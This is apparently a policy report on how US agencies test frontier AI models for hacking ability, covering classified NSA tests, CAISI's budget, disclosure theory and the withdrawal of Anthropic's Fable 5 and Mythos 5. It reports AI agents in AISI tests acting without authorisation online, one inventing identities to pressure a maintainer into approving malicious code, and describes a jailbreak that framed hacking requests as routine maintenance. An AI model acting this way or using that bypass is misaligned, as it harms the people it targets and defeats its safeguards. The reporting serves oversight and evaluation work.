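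Some developers of open models would rather be included. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked government-approved, and they weren't sure whether they could submit their own models.

### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. If a test uses a copy of a foreign ministry's network, publishing it would reveal that the NSA had mapped the network, and the ministry would change its defences. If a test uses one of the agency's own exploits, publishing it could let the software's maker patch the flaw the next day. Publication could also spoil the test for later models, as may have happened with the original ExploitBench.

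One argument for keeping the threshold secret is that a developer that knew it might train a model to score just below it. Keeping the tasks secret would also make this harder, though, and a company that wants to stay below the threshold for honest reasons needs to know where it is.

It is much harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Publishing how many days an agency has to decide, which officials take part and how to challenge a result would reveal nothing about targets or exploits. Cairncross has argued that ordinary regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was adopted, and that the government needs a flexible structure for exchanging information with companies. That is an argument for rules that officials can change quickly, but they could change a published document just as quickly.

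#### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A developer is often the best judge of whether a test of its model went wrong. Its engineers might recognise a broken tool or cheating from the test records. If the company receives only a label and not the records, such mistakes may never be corrected. An error that makes the model look weak is probably worse for the public than one that makes it look strong, because the company has no reason to complain about it.

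Even a test that works perfectly can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a model counts as covered if it succeeds in at least half of its runs, and the agency carries out 10. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent should not be covered, but it has a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least five times. A model with a true rate of 60 percent should be covered, but it has a 17 percent chance of falling short. With 100 runs, the chance of wrongly labelling the weaker model falls to about 3 percent. A developer that knew the number of runs could ask for more. The government's actual threshold may be nothing like this one.

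Some of this information could reach developers without becoming public. An agency could show the full records to a few company employees with security clearances, or turn its findings into something less sensitive, as the NNSA did. If the reports about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA are right, a large developer can have staff working close to classified projects. A start-up with 30 employees is much less likely to have anyone with a clearance, so secrecy probably puts it at a greater disadvantage. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework.

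#### What outsiders lose

Private arrangements between agencies and companies don't help anyone else. If the NSA decides that a model is not covered, outsiders can't tell whether the agency ran a demanding test, a poor one or none. They also can't check a company's hints that it got a good result.

People who disagree about regulation have made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that only the technology companies know what is in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would give the job to a civilian body, wants oversight somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

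The tests themselves can also do harm. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, according to Nextgov/FCW, an agent invented online identities and pressured a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no real damage. Other testers could learn from the disclosure. If a secret test went wrong in the same way, the agency might warn other governments, but private evaluators would get no warning and could make the same mistake.

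The non-profit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under freedom of information law, then sued for them. In September, the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. They revealed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The organisation is continuing the case.

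### The pause in CAISI's publications

Secrecy briefly extended to the civilian testers too. On June 9, a week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. Gizmodo relayed that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

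Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

CAISI was publishing again within weeks. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model, followed six days later. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an August report on GLM-5.3 and guidance on how companies should respond to incidents during training and testing. On November 24, the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, opened a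 draft guide to measuring uplift for public comment until February 22, 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

All three of the models in these new evaluations are Chinese. American models appear in the Kimi K3 study mostly as an unnamed group for comparison:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
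| Exploits that took full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison, so CAISI had the access it needed to report on each model individually. It said that Kimi K3 is well behind the American frontier, but not which American company's model is best at writing exploits.

CAISI was already publishing evaluations of Chinese models before the June instruction, including two of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. The most recent evaluation of an American model on its list dates from its time as the US AI Safety Institute. The pause seems to have interrupted CAISI's publications for a few weeks without changing their subject much. Its remit covers both American and foreign systems, so what it publishes depends on policy or on what developers will agree to. Readers have had to rely mainly on the British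 institute, the companies and private evaluators for detailed public results on named American models.

### Reports that officials stopped unreleased models

The least certain part of the record is what the NSA does with its findings. In December, VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and didn't know why officials kept it hidden, though he thought the government had handled the encryption findings sensibly. He named no source for the claim, and didn't identify the models or explain what was wrong with them.

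Some of these cases may already be public. In June the government forced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market, and Forlini reports that it then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave it early access to its cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. If VandeHei's "several" includes the two Anthropic models, only one or two cases may still be hidden. The NSA's request that developers pause cryptography research was a separate intervention, since it concerned research rather than a particular model.

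"Rejected" is also a strong word for a voluntary scheme. Officials may have used export controls, as they did against Anthropic, or they may have used no formal power. A company might withdraw a model after a single phone call and describe the delay as technical.

If the report is right, the NSA knows more about unreleased models than the published agreements suggest, and learns this early enough to affect their release. The models' developers would know that officials had objected but might not know what the classified tests had found, which would make the problem hard to fix. Rival developers with similar models might not learn that there was a problem.

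## Whether governments have the people and money to find out

An agency with early access to a model still has to be able to test it well. Evaluation capacity is the ability to turn access into knowledge of what the model can do. It has five parts:

- Skilled staff: some must know how to break into networks and others how to get the most out of a model. People who can do both are rare.
- Computing: the agency needs enough to give the model many attempts with large budgets. If it holds the weights, it also needs the chips to run them.
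- Test environments: these are cyber ranges and unpublished tasks that the model can't have met in training.
- Cleared facilities: secret tests need buildings and computers approved for secret work. An ordinary government cloud service, such as the one through which federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, isn't enough.
- Time: the staff need weeks with each model.

A shortage of one resource can waste the others. For example, an agency that buys a good cyber range but has no one to interpret the results will learn little from it.

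### Full access with two evaluators

Suppose a developer gives an agency a version of its model without safeguards, the model's full written reasoning, free computing and the whole 30 days. The developer reports a success rate of 60 percent on 200 hacking tasks. The agency has two people who can do this work. All the figures are invented.

The quickest option is to rerun the developer's 200 tasks with the developer's software. The two evaluators get 59 percent and tell ministers they have confirmed the result. They have shown that the developer reported its test honestly, but if the tasks leave out evasion, or a faulty tool holds the model back, the rerun has the same flaw.

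Writing new tasks takes longer. If each one takes a specialist four days, two people can write ten in 20 working days, which is nearly the whole window. Suppose the model then solves six of the ten. At 95 percent confidence, its true success rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so the agency can't tell whether the developer's figure of 60 percent is too high or too low. The agency will probably quote the developer's figure in its briefing. Twenty evaluators could write 100 tasks in the same time, and 60 successes would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 percent.

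A company official said Anthropic briefed CISA and NIST on Mythos Preview around the time it announced the model. But Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that meetings with industry are usually a waste of time unless an agency has staff who can analyze what they learn and check the analysis with the people who run the systems.

### Money and staff at the testing institutes

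CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of this. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. The fund announced the $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in July 2024 (GSA, 2024). CAISI's funding will drop by a third when the loan runs out, unless Congress replaces it.

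Other sources give slightly different totals. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation from NIST's budget office, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $11.0 million. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, gives $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. By the letter's figures, CAISI, which is responsible for testing the world's most capable models, gets about half a percent of NIST's budget.

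Britain spends far more. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ because the first evidently counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding and the second does not. Six times $15 million with the loan is $90 million, and eight times $10 million without it is $80 million, so both put AISI's budget at roughly $80 to $90 million a year. AISI also has up to twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing, higher pay or outside specialists such as the firm that helped it build Zero Energy.

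These figures understate what the United States as a whole can do. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies through its taskforce, and the NSA's budget is secret.

### What CISA has lost and what the NSA won't disclose

CISA has to help run the classified benchmarking process with a much smaller staff than it had in early 2025. The administration has cut the agency's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute strongly critical of the administration, published the paper in June. By then, the White House had also proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget, and the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since President Trump took office.

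Losing the senior officials may do more harm than the overall cut. A benchmark needs people who can judge whether a test resembles the attacks that utilities and hospitals face, and junior staff take years to learn this. The Brennan Center points out that the June order doesn't say how CISA or the NSA will staff the work. It thinks the order relies on the Treasury to fill the gap, although the Treasury's experience is mostly with threats to banks.

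The NSA avoided steep cuts, but in 2025 it lost some of its leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. It has had an AI Security Center since 2023 but doesn't publish the centre's budget or staff numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether a dozen or several hundred people there test models.

The demands on those people are growing. Under a June national security directive, intelligence and defence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and buy from a range of suppliers, Defense One reports. Each new supplier means another model to test, and to test again when a new version comes out. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, also said a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" that its use of the models complied with the law.

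Government pay makes hiring harder. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer can pay an experienced researcher several times that. An intelligence agency can offer work that would be illegal anywhere else, such as breaking into foreign networks, but this probably attracts hackers more than it attracts specialists in training models. The NSA may therefore find it easier to add to its existing hacking expertise than to hire those specialists.

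### Whether computing or skilled labour runs out first

In AISI's results on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in computing, so 1 percent of CAISI's $15 million would pay for almost 900 runs.

Labour costs more than the runs themselves, because someone has to read the records of each run to rule out cheating and broken tools. If this takes two hours a run, 900 runs need 1,800 hours of reading, or most of a year's work for one person. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, or about $125 an hour, reading each run would cost about $250. A second model could do the first reading, but a person would still need to check some of its work. Someone also has to build the range first, which took AISI five months.

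An agency can also buy computing much faster than it can hire. With an account at the developer or a cloud company, it could spend $150,000 on runs within weeks, while a new evaluator may wait months for a security clearance.

Computing becomes the tighter limit when an agency wants to know what a patient, well-funded attacker could do. Doubling the budget eight times would raise the cost of a run from $168 to about $43,000. Showing that a success rate is below 1 percent takes 299 straight failures, which at that price would cost nearly $13 million, most of CAISI's funding for the year. A developer or a large intelligence agency could afford such a test, but CAISI could hardly afford it for one model, let alone for models from five companies.

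For the tests AISI has published, skilled people are by far the scarcer resource. CAISI's small budget matters mainly because it limits how many of them the centre can employ.

### What the developers' system cards credit

If AISI's extra capacity makes a difference, the institute should find more. Transformer compared AISI with CAISI using developers' system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 all list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Both companies have testing agreements with CAISI, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

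The comparison favours AISI, but credits are a poor measure of what an institute knows. The developer decides what goes in the card. A vulnerability here usually means a way round the model's safeguards, so an institute that spent its time measuring how well the model hacks with the safeguards off might not get a credit. CAISI may also have given its findings to the developer privately, or made them in a classified setting where the company couldn't publish them.

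CAISI may also have tested the Anthropic model too late for its results to go in the card. Transformer reports that the testing seems to have taken place only days before the company took the model offline on June 12. Officials had just told CAISI to pause its public reports, and may not have wanted its work to appear in a company's document either.

When a system card doesn't credit CAISI, therefore, CAISI may have run no test, run one that found nothing, or found something that nobody published. The Kimi K3 study shows that CAISI could run serious cyber tests on American models. AISI probably finds more than CAISI, given its staff and money, but we can't tell from the system cards how much more.

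### Where the American expertise is

People who follow the US government disagree about which part of it can test frontier models. One account is that only the NSA can test the top ones, and VandeHei's report on the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models is consistent with this.

Others think the best people are at CAISI. Transformer describes the centre as widely thought to have "some of the strongest technical talent in Washington", and names Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. When Elizabeth Kelly left as head of CAISI's predecessor in early 2025, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill, according to Fortune (2025). But she was praising her own staff, and the centre has since had departures. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, also said that CAISI had the necessary expertise, according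 to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). That endorsement isn't neutral, since software companies might well prefer a civilian partner with no power to compel them.

The two accounts mostly concern different skills. CAISI's researchers come from the field that builds models, so they should be better at getting a model to show its full ability and at noticing when a low score came from a bad prompt. NSA operators should be better at judging whether an attack would work against a defended foreign network. A good test of offensive capability needs both kinds of skill. Anthropic reportedly sent engineers to help the NSA use Mythos, which casts doubt on the claim that only the NSA can run such a test.

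The June order nevertheless gives the decision to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outsider with the right technical skills can catch mistakes. Under the order, CISA and the Treasury share the work of designing the test. If the Brennan Center is right about how little each can contribute, the NSA has more influence over the test than the order suggests.

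### Hiring from the companies

The people who know most about testing a frontier model work for frontier developers, so a government that lacks evaluators could try to hire some of them. They know, for example, which results a company's report tends to leave out. But they may own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return, and so might treat that company too leniently or its rivals too harshly.

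CAISI nearly got a director of this kind in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, and then replaced him within days. The accounts differ on why:

- A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department selected someone else.
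- Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.
- Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also gives four days, and puts the removal down to his ties to Anthropic.

At the time, the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, so "ties to Anthropic" could refer to a conflict of interest or just to Burns having worked for the administration's opponent. A government worried about a conflict of interest could have required him to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his former employers. But he had worked for two of the five developers with testing agreements, and those two made most of the models that worried officials in 2026, so he would have missed much of the director's job. The same rule would disrupt a junior evaluator's work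 much less, since a colleague could take over the Anthropic tests.

The administration doesn't seem to object to former AI company staff in general, since Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still at CAISI in the summer. But an Anthropic researcher who saw what happened to Burns would have reason to hesitate before giving up a much higher salary for a post that might last less than a week.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. This background avoided the conflict but gave him less direct experience of frontier models. Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

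People who never worked for a developer can also face complaints about conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These ties don't prove that the money shaped the policies, but disqualifying people over them would leave the government with even fewer specialists to choose from.

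Borrowing staff from a developer creates a greater conflict of interest than hiring them. The engineers that Anthropic reportedly placed at the NSA would still have been company employees, which would have made them poorly suited to check whether Anthropic had understated the model's dangers.

### Bills to fund CAISI and put it in law

The executive branch created CAISI, so a president could close it or change its job without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

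Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for CAISI was $20 million.

| Proposal or budget | Amount a year | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | In force |
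| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Passed committee in June 2026 |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Sent to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |
| AISI, for comparison | $80–90 million | Implied by press reports |

The president's request is higher than the amount in Obernolte's bill. According to Gates and Szakal, the money would pay for CAISI to lead US testing of commercial models, including for cybersecurity, and to study Chinese models. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". So the administration and the committee both want a larger centre but disagree on how much larger.

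The most ambitious plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of frontier models. It would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought that part went too far. Transformer judged in the summer that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. A separate Democratic bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), also has a section on CAISI.

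The limit on CAISI's hiring could matter as much as its money. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire, and he withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit. At the assumed $250,000 each, an extra $10 million would pay for 40 specialists. If the limit is much lower than that, CAISI could end up with more computing than its staff can use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A basis in law might help the centre recruit, since specialists are more likely to leave a company for an institution that looks likely to last.

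In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, so the committee's vote in June had not yet brought it any money. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

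## Whether a developer's account can be believed

An agency without enough people to test a model has to rely largely on what the developer tells it. Developers have reasons to overstate a model's hacking ability and reasons to understate it, and one company can have both at once.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Hacking ability helps developers sell their models, because companies that want to secure their software will pay for the model that finds the most flaws. A model that alarms ministers may also attract investors and staff. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares.

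A developer may also exaggerate the danger to influence the rules. Strict rules can help a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Critics call it regulatory capture when a company gets rules written to suit itself, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a view that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos's dangers invited the government's action in June, though the article describes the abilities as probably real. AISI's tests support that description, so Anthropic's motive to exaggerate isn't evidence enough that it exaggerated.

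A developer's main reason to understate a model's hacking ability is fear that its release will be delayed or restricted. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. In June, an administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were below Mythos' level, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A rival with a model near that level would have a good reason to describe it as slightly weaker.

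Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, as having no unique offensive capabilities. These claims are consistent because Fable has much stronger safeguards, but both also suit the company. The first helps it sell Mythos to defenders, and the second helps it keep Fable on general sale.

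### What silence reveals

In 1981, two economists worked out what a listener should conclude when someone with better information and their own interests says nothing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* considers sellers who can back up their claims about a product. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who offers no evidence, so any seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to provide some. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

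Those sellers want to look good, whereas a developer that fears delay wants its model to look harmless, so the same reasoning applies in reverse. Suppose a model's hacking ability is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely. The government delays the release by as many weeks as the level it expects. The developer wants the shortest delay and can either prove the model's level or stay silent.

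1. If every developer stayed silent, the government would expect the average, 3, and impose three weeks. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would do better to prove their level.
2. Silence would then come only from levels 3, 4 and 5, which average 4. A developer at level 3 would therefore speak up too.
3. That leaves levels 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so a developer at level 4 would also speak up.
4. Only developers at level 5 are still silent, and the government imposes five weeks on them.

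In this example the government learns every developer's level without testing anything. Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this may not work. Dye was writing about investors, who can't tell whether a silent company manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose half of the developers don't know their level. Out of 100 developers, 50 then have nothing to disclose, and the other 50 know their level, with ten at each. Those at levels 1, 2 and 3 still prove it. The 70 silent developers are the 50 who don't know, whose models average 3, plus ten at level 4 and ten at level 5. The expected level behind silence is:

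(50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 70 ≈ 3.4

A developer at level 3 still does better by disclosing, because it waits three weeks instead of 3.4, but developers at levels 4 and 5 now do better by staying silent. Silence shortens a level 5 developer's wait by more than a week and a half. The government is right on average, but it releases the most dangerous models too early and holds back weak, untested models for too long.

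The example also shows why a duty to disclose may discourage testing. If the government could see which developers had tested, those that had would end up revealing their level and would wait three weeks on average, the same as developers that hadn't tested. Testing would cost money and, on average, gain the developer nothing with the government. A disclosure rule therefore works much better if developers also have to test.

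### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied claims that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. If a developer wanted only the shortest delay, it would always claim to be at level 1, so the government would ignore the claim and impose a three-week delay on every developer.

Crawford and Sobel found that such talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests partly agree, though it is usually vague. Suppose the developer also fears an attack that uses its model, and so wants a delay in weeks equal to the model's level minus one. It can then credibly tell the government only whether the model is at level 5. If it says the model is at level 5, the government imposes a delay of five weeks. Otherwise the government expects the average of levels 1 to 4 and imposes two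 and a half weeks.

A developer at level 5 wants a four-week delay, which is closer to the five weeks that follow a warning than to the two and a half that follow silence, so it gives the warning. A developer at level 4 wants three weeks, which is closer to two and a half, so it keeps quiet. If developers wanted delays two weeks shorter than their levels, even one at level 5 would want only three weeks and prefer to keep quiet, and no claim would be credible.

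An official who knows that a developer fears restriction should take its alarming claims more seriously than its detailed reassurances. If the developer instead wants to seem more capable than it is, the official should give more weight to its admissions of weakness.

### Where the theory fails in practice

The government has to know what the developer wants before it can interpret silence. Suppose instead that developers want to impress, for example because customers pay more for a model they believe is at a higher level. The results reverse:

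| | Developer wants a short delay | Developer wants to impress |
|---|---|---|
| Silent if all know their level | Level 5 | Level 1 |
| Silent if half don't know | Levels 4 and 5, and those who don't know | Levels 1 and 2, and those who don't know |
| Expected level if half don't know | About 3.4 | About 2.6 |

Anything a developer tells ministers in public also reaches its customers and investors, so an official may not be able to tell which audience the developer mainly wanted to influence.

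The assumption that a developer can prove its model's level is probably the least realistic. A developer can prove that a model succeeds at an attack by showing the working exploit, but no number of failed runs proves that the model can't do it. Suppose developers could prove only that a model reaches a level, and not that it goes no higher. Those who wanted to impress would still prove their model's full level, but those who wanted a short delay would all stay silent, and the government would be back to expecting a 3.

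Developers may also be wrong about how well their own models can hack, as OpenAI probably was before the break-in at Hugging Face. And the theory assumes that the developer can predict how the government will respond, which Anthropic evidently could not do in June.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards and released Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Both used the same underlying model, so the case for selling Fable to the public depended on its safeguards.

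Relations between Anthropic and officials were already bad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive its earlier Mythos model. The company later told them about some 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, at least one agency wanted restrictions before it had seen evidence that anyone could bypass Fable's safeguards.

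Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person close to the company told teiss, a security news site, that the government had also helped to test the model. The dispute then developed within two days:

- June 11: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.
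- June 12, 1 p.m.: Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The source said they cited a national security threat but gave no details.
- June 12, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed export controls on both models.
- June 12, about 10 p.m.: Users lost access to Fable.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to the models. US export law treats giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point out that the letter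 would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers Congress had not designed for public AI services, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

#### How serious the bypass was

Fable refused to do some security work until Amazon's researchers presented the request as routine maintenance. Administration officials said this workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same work without any bypass.

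Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that in one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

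The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shared Amazon's paper with her privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she reports that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and that turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work. She argued that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders, and that foreign models beyond the reach of US export controls would still do it.

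Anthropic chose her, probably expecting a favourable opinion. The administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", Axios reports, but she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Her description of what the researchers did matters more than her politics or her opinion of export controls, because Amazon and the government both had the paper and could have corrected her.

Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their view that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledges that the signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter is evidence of what other models could do but not of what Amazon had found.

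The comparison with other models is a strong argument against uplift, because an attacker gained nothing from using Fable if Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's demonstration. But the comparison doesn't show whether a determined attacker could have used the bypass for harder tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic reported that testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks. This makes a deeper breach less likely but doesn't rule it out.

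#### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks gave the administration's version the day after the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei had refused because he didn't consider the flaw serious, and they had imposed the controls reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Anthropic had warned for months that a model like this was too dangerous to release without protection, so officials had some reason to be surprised when it played down a flaw in that protection.

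A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. The two sides also disagreed about whether officials could reach Amodei. An official said the company had told them he was at a wellness retreat, while the source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives had responded within 15 minutes. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people defending their own side's conduct, so it's hard to say who was right.

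Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with Amazon's finding. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion when discussing the bypass. If officials had secret evidence of Chinese access, Anthropic was responding only to the part of their case it knew about.

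#### The government's own tests

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that CAISI is responsible for them in his department. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

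A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The account doesn't show whether the tests were run before or after the letter, which came about a day after Jassy's call. A day is long enough to confirm that a simple bypass works, but probably too short to find out how far the bypass extends or to compare Fable carefully with half a dozen other models.

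Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to the same official, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its first changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic says its new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris seems to have been right when she said that trying to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, but wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix it.

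Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official's account could still be true, because safeguards can be much stronger than any rival's and still have one hole that an agency wants closed. But CAISI's public reports were on hold at the time, so readers have to rely on Anthropic for CAISI's opinion and on an unnamed official for its objections.

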